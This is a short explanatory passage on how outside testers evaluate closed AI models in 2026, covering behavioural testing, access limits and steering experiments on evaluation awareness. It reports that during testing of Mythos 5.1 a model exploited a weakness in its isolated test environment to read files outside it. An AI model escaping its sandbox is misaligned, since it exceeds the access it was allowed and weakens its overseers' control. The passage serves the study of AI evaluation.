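Outside testers of closed models in 2026 have often concentrated on behaviour. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated computer networks. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Testers can make both observations by giving a model tasks and watching what it does. Charnock and colleagues found that deeper access was still rare.

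An evaluator with only text access can repeat a developer's prompt tests but not its steering experiments. Independent researchers can try the steering method on open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. Such results can show whether the method is sound, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's measurement of the effect's size in a closed model unless the developer lets someone else steer that model.
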